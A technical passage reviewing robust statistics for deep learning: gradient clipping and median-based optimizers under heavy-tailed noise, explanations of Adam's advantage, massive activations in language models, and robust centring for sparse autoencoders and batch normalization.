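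Clipping each example's gradient can cause a large bias. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which training should make equal to the mean of a dataset in which 99% of the values are 0 and 1% are 100. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for a value y is w − y, and w should end at 1. If the program clips each example's gradient at 10, the rare examples contribute −10 instead of about −99. The average update is then zero when 0.99w = 0.01 × 10, which gives w = 0.10. If the program instead clips the average gradient of 64 examples at 10, the clipping almost never takes effect and w ends near 1.

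### A limit that grows within the batch

Nobile and Grohs clip the k-th gradient in a batch at αk^(1/β). Here α and β are parameters of their method and have nothing to do with the tail index or the log-variance. The estimate of the full gradient is

(1/n) · Σ min(1, αk^(1/β)/|g_k|) · g_k, summed over k = 1 to n.

With α = σ and β = p, they prove that the estimate with a growing limit has an expected squared error of at most 8σ² n^(−2(p−1)/p). The calculation above gives the same rate for a single limit of σn^(1/p), with a constant of 2 instead of 8. The advantage of the growing limit is that it doesn't depend on the batch size.

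The bound is of little use for small batches. An estimate of zero already has a squared error of at most σ², because the norm of the full gradient is at most σ. The bound is below σ² only for batches of more than 8 examples when p = 2, more than 22 when p = 1.5 and more than 512 when p = 1.2.

The same term appears in the guarantee for training. If Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and the step size η is small enough for the curvature of the loss, the squared length of the full gradient, averaged over T steps, is expected to be at most

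2Δ/(ηT) + 8σ² n^(−2(p−1)/p).

With a fixed batch size, more steps do not shrink the second term. For both terms to shrink together, the batch size must grow like T for p = 2 and like T^1.5 for p = 1.5. The total number of examples then matches the lower bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for every first-order method. The user must know p and σ, and σ has to account for the whole gradient, not just its noise, so it is large early in training, when the full gradient is large.

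### Tests on a quadratic, AlexNet and GPT-2

In their simplest test, Nobile and Grohs minimised half the squared length of a vector of ten weights. Each example's gradient was the weight vector plus noise from a symmetric power law. They used batches of 64, 2,000 steps and a step size of 0.01. They did not tune any parameters, setting α = β = 1 and the limit for ordinary clipping to 1. Plain SGD did so badly that they left it out. The table gives the length of the gradient, averaged over the steps and over ten runs.

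| Tail index of the noise | Clipping the batch average | Normalizing the batch average | Clipping each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 0.227 |
| 1.5 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.267 |
| 1.2 | 1.071 | 1.071 | 0.329 |

Part of this gap comes from the settings. With β = 1, the per-example limit rose from 1 to 64 within each batch, while the batch average could never be longer than 1, so per-example clipping could take much longer steps towards the minimum. The smallest gradients reached during training differed much less, at 0.0937 and 0.0940 for a tail index of 1.5. Per-example clipping still did better after Nobile and Grohs tuned every method. The noise was symmetric, so this test does not show the bias that skewed gradients would cause.

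The second test trained AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. All three methods used momentum, so each update followed a running average of recent gradients. Training lasted 300 passes through 45,000 images.

| Method | Limit | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 57.96% | 119 minutes |
| Clipping the batch average | 15 | 58.84% | 122 minutes |
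| Clipping each example | 45 | 64.64% | 162 minutes |

Per-example clipping took about 1.3 times as long, but after 119 minutes it had a validation accuracy of 64.40%, against 58.90% for the unclipped run. Batch clipping made almost no difference because it affected only 0.13% of the updates, or about one per pass through the data. Nobile and Grohs also tried batch clipping with lower limits and other step sizes, but neither helped.

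They suggest that a small number of images with very large gradients explain the result. But their per-example limit clipped the gradients of about 11 of the 64 images in a typical batch, or 17%. Reducing the weight of that many images moves the estimate away from the mean and towards a typical value. The better accuracy suggests that this change of target was useful. It is weaker evidence that the mean itself was hard to estimate. The runs in the table used the same limit for every example, whereas the theory uses a growing limit. The growing limit reached at most 59.42% validation accuracy after 40 passes, against 60.20% for the constant limit and 57.82% for batch clipping.

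For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the extra computation for per-example clipping outweighed the gain, so Nobile and Grohs clipped the gradient of each micro-batch instead. Most guides advise against this because gradient accumulation is meant to reproduce the gradient of one large batch. They trained the model on web text for 5,000 steps, each with 64 micro-batches of eight sequences, using a clipping limit of 1. The table gives the final validation loss.

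| Learning rate | One clip after accumulation | Clipping each micro-batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 3.3495 | 3.3405 |
| 0.0008 | 3.3114 | 3.3059 |
| 0.0010 | 3.2922 | 3.2830 |

Clipping micro-batches lowered the loss each time, reducing perplexity by 0.5% to 0.9%, and took 1.3% longer on a single processor. Raising the learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0010 improved the loss about six times as much, and the best rate was the highest one tried. The paper gives one loss per setting, so chance could account for part of the gain from clipping. These runs also used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient, and the theorems for SGD do not cover it.

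### Normalized, sign and median updates

Normalized SGD divides the batch gradient by its length, so every update has a length equal to the step size. Clipping becomes normalization when the limit is shorter than every gradient, which is why the two columns in the quadratic test agree, but normalized SGD has no limit to tune. Nobile and Grohs report that Hübler, Fatkhullin and He proved in 2024 that normalized SGD reaches the best possible rate under infinite variance. The proof bounds the average length of the gradient, not its average squared length, and the best step size depends on the initial gap Δ.

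Normalization estimates the average direction of the batch gradients, which can differ from the direction of the average gradient. In the single-weight example, 53% of batches of 64 contain no value of 100. For any w between 0 and 1, more than half of the updates therefore reduce w, although following the full gradient would increase it, and w ends near 0. Most batches of 512 contain several large values, and w ends near 0.98. The bias therefore matters most when the noise is skewed and batches are too small to regularly include the rare examples.

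A sign update moves every parameter by the same fixed amount, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient. This is the same as normalization in one dimension, but with many parameters it also removes the differences in gradient scale between them.

Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues (2024), in *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient*, connect these methods to the geometric median. One can search for the geometric median of the gradients by keeping a running estimate m and moving it towards each new gradient g by at most τ:

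m ← m + clip(g − m, τ).

The training step then uses m, the running estimate of the median, in place of the gradient. If the procedure minimises the expected squared distance to the gradients instead of the expected distance, it becomes ordinary momentum, which estimates the mean. If m is reset to zero at every step, the formula reduces to ordinary clipping. Clipping each coordinate separately or using sign updates estimates the coordinate-wise median. Carrying m across steps requires only one gradient per step, but m then estimates the median over recent steps, during which the weights have changed.

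Schaipp and colleagues assume symmetric noise, for which the mean and the median are the same. In a test with symmetric α-stable noise of index 1.1, the median of five gradients per step gave the lowest loss, and the average of five did not converge. When they let the noise grow with the weights, the average diverged immediately. The running medians were less accurate than the median of five, but they reached a much lower loss than clipping the gradient directly. On three small language tasks, the running geometric median beat SGD with momentum on two and tied on the third. The running coordinate-wise median was worse on all three, and neither matched Adam.

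### The medoid of block averages

*Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* (Vukovic and Jakovetic, 2026) adapts median of means. From the averages of M blocks, the method picks the medoid, which is the average with the smallest total distance to the others. Comparing all pairs takes about M²d operations for d parameters, a small amount of computation compared with the backward pass when M is small. Unlike the geometric median, the medoid needs no iterative search.

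With five blocks, the medoid has finite variance whenever the noise has a finite moment of some order p above 1, because the medoid can lie far from the full gradient only if at least three blocks do. If one block is off by more than u with probability of order u^(−p), three are off together with probability of order u^(−3p), which falls fast enough for the variance to be finite. If p is above 4/3, three blocks are enough.

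The proof that the medoid is unbiased assumes symmetric noise. Under this assumption, flipping the sign of every noise vector also flips the noise of the chosen block, so that noise averages to zero. For skewed noise, Vukovic and Jakovetic prove convergence only if the blocks grow during training or a noiseless gradient is available at some reference point. The next table compares the methods on the single-weight example, where the noise is extremely skewed.

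| Method | Where w ends (the mean is 1) |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 1 |
| Clipping the average of 64 examples at 10 | 1.00 |
| Clipping each example at 10 | 0.10 |
| Medoid of five blocks of 12 examples | 0.10 |
| Normalized or sign update, batches of 64 | 0 |
| Median of the per-example gradients | 0 |

The medoid also discards data. When the noise is Gaussian and there are many parameters, the M block means are all about equally far from one another, so the choice among them is nearly random. The squared error is then close to that of a batch M times smaller.

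In their main experiment on real data, Vukovic and Jakovetic trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256 images. Over five runs, the medoid of three blocks reached 81.4% test accuracy, against 77.1% for plain SGD, and took 2.2 times as long. They attribute the gain to leaving out the extreme gradients of the hardest images. But each medoid update uses only about 85 images, which could also explain the gain, since smaller batches often improve test accuracy. A plain SGD run with batches of 85 would have separated the two explanations. The coordinate-wise median of three blocks, which also resists outliers, reached only 76.7%. Xie and colleagues found that gradient noise across minibatches was nearly Gaussian for about 93% of the parameters of the same type of network on CIFAR-10, so there may have been few extreme gradients to remove.

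### Does heavy-tailed noise explain Adam's advantage?

Adam is the standard optimizer for language models. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the root-mean-square of that parameter's recent gradients. It trains language models much faster than plain SGD, but SGD does as well or better on many image tasks. Zhang and colleagues proposed that heavy-tailed gradient noise is one cause of this difference, because the noise had a long tail in BERT, where Adam works better, and looked Gaussian in ResNet-50, where SGD works better. When they estimated the variance of BERT's gradient from increasingly large samples, the estimate had still not settled at close to 10 million samples.

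Either the attention layers or the data can produce the long tail in BERT's gradient noise. The noise kept its long tail when random Gaussian vectors replaced the word embeddings. A version of the network without attention had a long tail on Wikipedia text but not on the Gaussian vectors.

Their training results only partly support the explanation. Clipping the batch gradient made SGD faster on BERT but left it far behind Adam. They beat Adam only when they clipped each parameter's gradient separately, with limits based on a running estimate of its size. On the 12-layer BERT, this gave a validation loss of 1.615, against 1.718 for Adam. Such limits also correct for differences in scale between parameters, which would help even if the noise were Gaussian.

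Adam comes close to clipping each parameter's gradient separately. Zhang and colleagues show that RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of the gradient, takes steps within a factor of two of those taken with such clipping. With the averaging constant of 0.95 from the GPT-2 test, the equivalent clipping threshold is 4.4 times the root-mean-square of the parameter's recent gradients.

### When plain SGD converges under infinite variance

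Zhang and colleagues base their theoretical argument on a simple example with loss x²/2 and gradient noise ξ of infinite variance. One step of size η from x = 0 leads to −ηξ, whose expected square is infinite, and it stays infinite after every later step. Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2026), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, call this example fairly artificial. If the noise follows a symmetric power law with index 1.5 and minimum magnitude 1, and η = 0.01, the first step ends more than 1 away from the minimum with probability only 1 in 1,000. These rare large steps make the expected square infinite, but moments of order below 1.5 are finite.

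Fatkhullin and colleagues therefore measure the error of SGD in other ways, such as its p-th power. They assume the gradient has a finite moment of order p and the step sizes shrink on a fixed schedule. For convex losses on a bounded region, plain SGD then converges at the best rate any method can achieve. The same holds for strongly convex losses, which have a minimum curvature, and there the user doesn't need to know p.

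For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they prove that plain SGD still converges if the curvature is bounded, but more slowly than clipped or normalized SGD. The number of examples needed to reach a gradient of length ε grows like ε^(−2p/(p−1)) for plain SGD and like ε^(−2−p/(p−1)) for clipped and normalized SGD.

| Order p of the finite moment | Plain SGD: extra data to halve the gradient | Clipped or normalized SGD |
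|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 64 times | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times | 256 times |

Plain SGD is also less reliable than normalized methods. As the allowed failure probability δ shrinks, the data it needs grows at least as fast as δ^(−1/(p−1)), while the data normalized methods need grows only as a power of log(1/δ). At the SGD rate with p = 1.5, cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% takes 100 times as much data.

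Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise*, prove that SGD with momentum converges under a different condition: between any two points x and y, the gradient may change by at most a constant times |x − y|^ν, with ν + 1 ≤ p. Ordinary smoothness (ν = 1) satisfies this condition only if the variance is finite. For p = 1.5, the gradient can grow no faster than the square root of the distance. The loss x²/2 from Zhang and colleagues' example violates the condition because its gradient grows in proportion to the distance. For nonconvex losses, the proven error after T steps falls like T^(−1/6) at p = 1.5, compared with T^(−1/5) for the best clipped and normalized methods.

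These proofs weaken the claim that plain SGD must fail under heavy-tailed noise. Clipping may still help, since it has better guarantees for non-convex losses.

### The gap without noise

Kunstner and colleagues (2023) compared Adam with gradient descent using the full dataset at every step, which eliminates gradient noise. Adam still did better, as Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) describe in *Linear Attention is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)*. Heavy-tailed noise therefore isn't necessary for Adam's advantage, although it could increase that advantage when batches are small.

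Ahn and colleagues list other explanations for Adam's advantage over SGD. In one study of transformers, the ratio of the largest curvature to the median curvature was about 1.4 to 3.5 times higher along SGD's path than along Adam's, and a higher ratio slows gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues also reproduced Adam's advantage in a three-layer transformer without nonlinear activations, trained on small regression problems with Gaussian data. The gradient noise was heavy-tailed even in this model. The heavy tail and the other features became more pronounced with more layers or heavier-tailed inputs. This fits the account of multiplied gains in deep networks but makes the causes harder to separate.

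Clipping can also help without any noise, because the curvature of a network's loss tends to grow with its gradient. For example, the loss x⁴/4 has gradient x³. Gradient descent from x = 10 with a step size of 0.1 first moves to x = −90, where the gradient is −729,000, and then diverges. If the gradient's magnitude is clipped to 10, x moves by at most 1 per step and steadily approaches the minimum. Faster training with clipping therefore doesn't show that the gradients are heavy-tailed.

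In 2024, Kunstner and other colleagues traced Adam's advantage to class imbalance, meaning that a few words are very common and many are rare. The effect appears in a simplified model where each word has one parameter and a loss equal to half the squared error times the word's frequency. A full-batch step of size η multiplies the error for a word of frequency f by 1 − ηf. If the most common word makes up 5% of the text, η has to stay below 40 to avoid divergence. With η = 20, the model learns that word in one step, while a word that makes up one token in 100,000 needs about 3,500 steps to halve its error. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, which cancels the frequency, so both words improve at a similar speed.

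The same rare words also make gradients heavy-tailed across minibatches. A language model can therefore have heavy-tailed gradient noise and train slowly under SGD even if the noise causes little of the slowness.

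## Robust statistics for activations

Extreme activations in a transformer follow a simpler pattern than extreme gradients. Most of them are the massive activations described earlier, which occur at a few fixed coordinates and tokens and hardly vary with the text. The distribution is therefore heavy-tailed across tokens and coordinates, which makes averages pooled over tokens the unreliable ones.

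### How large the largest values are

The 2024 paper *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* counts a coordinate as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues applied this criterion to 24 main checkpoints from eight families of open models. Each model processed the same 5,000 samples, about 19.5 million tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. Twenty of the checkpoints had massive activations. In 22 of the 24, the largest value was in the hidden state, which the skip connections carry from layer to layer. The table gives six examples.

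| Model | Largest value | Median in the same token | Ratio | Meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | yes |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 | 122 | 1,290 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,850 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.0 | 2,650 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 184 | no |

The count of 20 may be slightly too high. It includes Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B as meeting the criterion, but their reported peaks and medians give ratios of only 59 and 742.

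Larger models usually have higher peaks than smaller ones in the same family, but the differences between families are much bigger. Architecture seems to matter too. Two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size. This comparison covers only two pairs of models, so differences in training could also explain the gap.

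The peaks hardly depend on which texts the models process. For four models, Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on five random subsamples of 1,000 texts and five of 2,000. The standard deviation of the peak was at most 10.1% of its mean. If the distribution over examples had a heavy tail, the largest value would vary far more, as it does in the lognormal samples described earlier.

The largest values also form a separate cluster instead of a smooth tail. In the layer reported for Qwen2.5-7B, the hundredth-largest value was 12,224, only 8% below the largest, while the top 1% of values began at about 4. A Hill estimate from the hundred largest values would give a tail index above 12, which suggests a very light tail, even though these values are thousands of times larger than ordinary ones.

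### How a transformer produces them

Most current language models normalize each token's vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form in Llama and Qwen models that apply RMSNorm at the start of each block. One or two early feed-forward blocks write the large values into the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, this happens at the fourth of 64 alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. The skip connections then carry the values forward until block 62 adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

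If h is a token's normalized vector, the feed-forward block's output in an affected coordinate k is approximately

λ_k (s · h)²,

where λ_k is a large constant and s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. Most tokens are nearly at right angles to s, so their output is small. A token that lines up with s produces large values in all the affected coordinates at once, in nearly fixed ratios given by the constants λ_k.

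The first token lines up with s in almost every prompt because it can attend only to itself. Each early attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows, and these maps turn it towards s. When Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item in first position, more than 98% of the items produced massive activations in each of the seven models tested, though the same items rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can turn towards s in a similar way, because early attention heads at these tokens put most of their weight on the token itself.

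Normalization inside later blocks then makes the affected tokens almost identical. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of which equal 1,000 while the rest have size 1. After division by the root mean square, the two large coordinates are about 45 and the others about 0.05. The large ones account for 99.8% of the squared length, so two such tokens point in almost the same direction even if all their other coordinates differ.

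*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that normalization also helps create the large values. In Qwen3-4B, the learned scaling factors of the RMSNorm before the seventh layer's feed-forward block enlarge the first token's activation vector much more than the other tokens' vectors, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it further.

The size of the values depends on the design of the network. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, and its largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second RMSNorm at the end of each block reduced this to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Outliers can persist at a smaller size. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their final output, and a smaller outlier formed again there, concentrated on the start token.

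### What they do to 8-bit scaling

Engineers often convert activations to 8-bit integers to save memory and time. The simplest scheme uses one scale for all the values in a layer and maps the largest absolute value to 127. With a peak of 696,320, neighbouring integers represent values 5,483 apart, and every value below about 2,740 in absolute value rounds to zero. In Gemma3-27B-it, this zeroes more than 99% of the layer's values, because the top 1% begin at about 600.

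Chen and colleagues tested this at the peak layer of eight models, using 128 samples to set the scale and 256 to measure the error. They reported the ratio of total squared signal to total squared error in decibels, where 10 dB means a ratio of ten. Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a peak of only 122, reached 29.1 dB. Most models with medium or high peaks reached 10 to 14 dB. Two other Qwen3.5 models with fairly low peaks did much worse than the 0.8B model, so peak size was not the only influence.

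Setting the scale by the 99.9th percentile and clipping larger values to that limit made the results worse. Most models with medium or high peaks fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 dB, so the squared error was more than 90% of the squared signal. Massive activations account for most of the sum of squares in these layers, so clipping them removes most of the signal.

A measure based on squares is also largely insensitive to errors in ordinary values. If the massive activations hold 90% of the squared total, a scheme that keeps them exactly and rounds everything else to zero still scores 10 dB. Both groups of values matter, and the 2024 paper found that setting just a few massive activations to zero makes a model collapse. Some methods therefore keep the outlying coordinates in higher precision, and others rotate the hidden state to spread the large values over many coordinates.

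### Averages pooled over tokens

Suppose a coordinate equals 1,000 at the start token and averages zero over the other tokens. Its mean over all tokens is 50 for prompts of 20 tokens and 0.25 for prompts of 4,000 tokens. Two researchers studying the same network could get means that differ by a factor of 200 just because their prompts differ in length.

Start tokens distort the pooled variance more. If the ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1, one start token in 4,000 raises the overall standard deviation to about 16. A researcher who uses that figure to identify outliers will miss almost all the unusual values at the other 3,999 tokens.

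How tokens are sampled also affects the pooled mean. In a sample of whole prompts of equal length, each prompt contributes exactly one start token, so the mean is stable. Researchers who train on activations often mix tokens from many prompts and draw from the mixture at random, so the number of start tokens varies between samples. The coordinate's true mean is 0.25, but a random sample of 500 tokens from 4,000-token prompts contains no start token 88% of the time, and its mean is then about zero. If the sample contains one start token, its mean is about 2.

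### Constant offsets and dead features

A coordinate can also be large on every token, which needs a different remedy. This problem arises in work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions (features) from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches one concept. A sparse autoencoder subtracts a bias vector before choosing the features and adds it back afterwards. A feature that never switches on is called dead and wastes capacity.

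Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why some networks produce far more dead features than others. In these networks, a few coordinates hold a large and nearly constant value on every token. If the bias starts at zero, this offset dominates the input to every feature, and features that point away from it stay below zero on every token. The severity depends on

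γ = |μ| / |σ|,

where μ is the mean activation vector and σ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with one kind of feature death before training and 0.82 with the other.

This main finding does not involve heavy tails. A large offset makes the mean unusually easy to estimate, since the error of a mean over n independent tokens is about 1/(γ√n) of the mean's length. At γ = 15, a hundred tokens give an error of 0.7%. For the protein model AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean reduced the share of features that were dead before training from 98% to under 5%.

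Dropping the start token can't remove such an offset. In Vemula's standard 290-million-parameter model, the most prominent coordinate was only 1.01 times as large at the start token as over all tokens. In the model with the protected channel, the ratio was 3.4, so the start token mattered much more.

### When the mean is far from a typical token

Heavy tails affect the choice of centre in some models. Simon and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean of the token vectors with their geometric median and found close agreement in 15 of 19 models. In the other four, two vision models and two language models, a small fraction of tokens had extremely long vectors, which made the arithmetic mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of these four models, the long vectors also changed the mean's direction sharply, with a cosine of 0.29 to 0.72 between the mean and the median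 (1 would mean the same direction).

A small fraction of tokens can pull the mean far from the typical token. Suppose 99% of token vectors are centred 1 unit east of the origin, and 1% lie 200 units north. The arithmetic mean is 0.99 east and 2 north, so it is 2.2 times as long as the centre of the ordinary tokens and has a cosine of 0.44 with it. Each token pulls the geometric median with the same force, regardless of distance. If the ordinary tokens are typically 5 units from their centre, the outliers move the geometric median by only about 0.05.

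A larger sample would not fix the mean in this example, because the population mean is itself that far from an ordinary token. The right target for the autoencoder's bias is the centre of the ordinary tokens, since a feature responds to each token's position relative to the bias. The next table gives the share of dead features before training in the four models.

| Model | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
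|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (vision) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (vision) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (language) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (language) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the arithmetic mean was worse than subtracting nothing. Simon and colleagues show the layer with the largest gap between the two methods in each model, so these are the most extreme cases. Trimmed means and the coordinate-wise median gave nearly the same results as the geometric median, so limiting the influence of long vectors mattered more than the choice of robust estimator.

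Since 2023, researchers have often initialized the bias to a centre of the activations, in many cases the geometric median, but not consistently. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic centred the activations in 2023, and later Anthropic releases left this step out. A 2024 OpenAI paper said that the step "helps training" but gave no test of this.

### Computing the geometric median

The geometric median m of the vectors x_1, …, x_n minimises Σ|x_i − m|. At the minimum, the pulls of all the vectors cancel:

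Σ (x_i − m)/|x_i − m| = 0.

Each term has length 1, so a distant vector contributes no more to the sum than a nearby one. Rearranging gives m as a weighted average of the vectors with weights 1/|x_i − m|. Because these weights depend on m, we find m iteratively with Weiszfeld's algorithm, described earlier for block means. It starts from the arithmetic mean and repeatedly replaces the centre with the weighted average until the centre hardly moves.

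Take the four vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an outlier at (100, 0). Their arithmetic mean is (20, 0). Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median, started at the mean, moves the first coordinate from 20 to 5.9, 1.6, 0.74 and 0.70, and eventually to 0.58. The first few steps remove most of the outlier's influence. Moving the outlier to (1,000,000, 0) would not change the geometric median, because the outlier's pull depends only on its direction, which stays the same.

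If the centre lands on one of the vectors, that vector's distance is zero and its weight is undefined. Adding a tiny constant to every distance avoids this. Each step takes about as much work as computing one mean and n distances. Simon and colleagues used only 500 tokens, so with vectors of 4,096 coordinates each step processes about two million numbers.

### Variances when token lengths differ

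The variance is also a problem for the four models above, because squaring gives long token vectors more weight. Differences in length between tokens therefore inflate |σ| more than |μ| and make γ too small.

For example, suppose every token vector is the sum of a constant vector of length 10 and a varying part of length 1, so γ is 10. Now multiply 1% of the vectors by 20. The length of the mean rises from 10 to 11.9, but |σ| rises from 1 to 19, and γ falls to 0.6. The autoencoder still selects the same features for every token, because it ranks them within each token and multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the ranking.

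Simon and colleagues saw this effect in real networks. Across the layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B, the rank correlation between the raw γ and the share of dead features was −0.61, although their theory predicts a positive correlation. The layers with the strongest offsets also had the largest differences in length between token vectors, which hid the offsets. They therefore normalized each token's vector before computing μ and σ, but still trained the autoencoders on the original activations. Normalization raised γ by a median factor of 5.3 in DINOv3-7B, with a maximum of 16.9 in one layer. The factor was 2.5 in GPT-2 and only 1.1 in the protein model ESM3, whose token vectors have similar lengths.

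### Trimmed reconstruction errors

An average of ratios can have a heavy tail when some denominators are small. A sparse autoencoder's error on one token is usually the squared length of the difference between the activation h and its reconstruction, divided by the squared length of h. If the difference has length 10, the error is 0.01 when h has length 100 and 100 when h has length 1. One token in 1,000 with the shorter h then raises the mean error from 0.01 to 0.11.

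In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compared 844 autoencoders across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models to measure how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and to test whether the geometry of a layer's activations predicts that rate. Because the errors per token had such a long right tail that the mean was far from the median, they dropped the lowest and highest 5% of errors and averaged the rest. They counted active features only on the remaining tokens, so that both measurements come from the same tokens.

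The choice of robust summary made little difference. Replacing the trimmed mean with the median, the geometric mean or the angle between h and its reconstruction changed the share of variation that the geometry predicted (R²) by at most 0.03. Only the plain mean gave unstable results. The agreement among the robust summaries supports the comparison between layers, but a trimmed error ignores the worst 5% of tokens. Researchers who want to know how often an autoencoder fails badly need those tokens, and could report the share of bad failures separately.

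Dividing the total squared error by the total squared norm of all token activations would avoid small denominators, but the tokens with the largest norms would dominate both totals. An autoencoder that reconstructs the massive activations perfectly could score well even if it reconstructs ordinary tokens badly.

### Median statistics in batch normalization

In batch normalization, a few outlying images can distort the statistics for the whole batch. This matters most in test-time adaptation, where a network replaces its stored statistics with those of the current test batch to cope with changes such as blur or bad weather. An attacker who controls part of the batch can shift the mean and so change the predictions for other people's images.

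*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the channel mean with the median. It still measures spread with an average, the mean squared distance from the median. The table compares the two methods when an attacker alters some images in a batch of 200 to force a chosen wrong label on another image. The last two columns give the ordinary error rate, which is high because all the test images are heavily corrupted.

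| Test set | Altered images | Attack succeeds, mean | Attack succeeds, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 40 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR100-C | 40 | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The median limits how far an attacker can move the estimated centre, but the attacker can still move it. If 20% of the values in a channel are altered and all lie above the rest, the median of the whole batch is the 62.5th percentile of the unaltered values. For Gaussian values, that is 0.32 standard deviations above their true centre. With 40% altered, the shift is 0.97 standard deviations. The attack success rate on CIFAR10-C also rose, from 19% with 40 altered images to 38% with 80.

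The spread measured around the median is still sensitive to outliers. The mean squared distance from the median equals the variance plus the squared gap between mean and median, so it is never smaller than the variance. Suppose 999 values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one value is 1,000. Ordinary batch normalization shrinks the 999 values by a factor of about 32 and shifts them by one of their own standard deviations. Using the median instead of the mean shrinks them by about the same factor but hardly shifts them.

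Park and colleagues also tried using the median absolute deviation to estimate the spread. This gave a stronger defence but substantially reduced accuracy, especially on ImageNet-C. One likely reason is that the network was trained with means and variances, so any other statistic changes the scale of its layers' inputs. Even the median alone raised the ordinary error on ImageNet-C by 2.9 points. MedBN is therefore worth using when some inputs may be hostile or broken, but the experiments don't show any benefit for clean batches.

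### When a simpler fix is enough

A researcher can often avoid robust estimators by handling the extreme tokens separately. The first step is to compute the length of every token's activation vector in a few dozen prompts and list the tokens whose vectors are, say, more than ten times the median length.

If the only tokens with massive activations are start tokens, leaving out the first position is enough. This also works for models without a dedicated start token, because almost any word in first position produces massive activations. If full stops or line breaks produce them too, as in LLaMA2-7B, excluding tokens by the length of their activation vectors is safer than excluding them by position. An analysis that needs the start token, such as mean ablation at every position, can use a separate mean for it. Layers before the massive activations appear or after they cancel usually need no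 exclusions.

Normalizing each token is enough when tokens differ mainly in length and the question is about direction. It also suits questions about what an attention or feed-forward block receives, since the block normalizes its input anyway in most current designs. But normalization limits the influence of a massive activation without removing it. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, the large coordinates are still about 45 after normalization. One such token adds a negligible 0.01 to the pooled mean in prompts of 4,000 tokens. In prompts of 20 tokens it adds 2.3, which is larger than an ordinary value, so the start token should also be left out.

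In vision transformers, the tokens with extreme activations can be image patches at unpredictable positions, so excluding tokens by position fails. Excluding tokens by activation norm or using the geometric median works better.

Neither fix removes a constant offset. Subtracting the mean does, once the extreme tokens are gone.

The remaining values may still have a heavier tail than a Gaussian, though often only slightly. Simon and colleagues projected the activations of ESM3 onto random directions. In layer 29, one of the heavier-tailed layers, the largest of 100,000 projected values was typically 8.0 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.3 for Gaussian data. The activations had an excess kurtosis of 1.1, so estimating a variance to within 10% takes about 310 independent tokens instead of the 200 needed for Gaussian data, and an ordinary sample variance is good enough. Samples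 have to be much larger if the signal grows at different rates for different inputs, because the extreme values then belong to whole examples rather than to fixed positions or coordinates.
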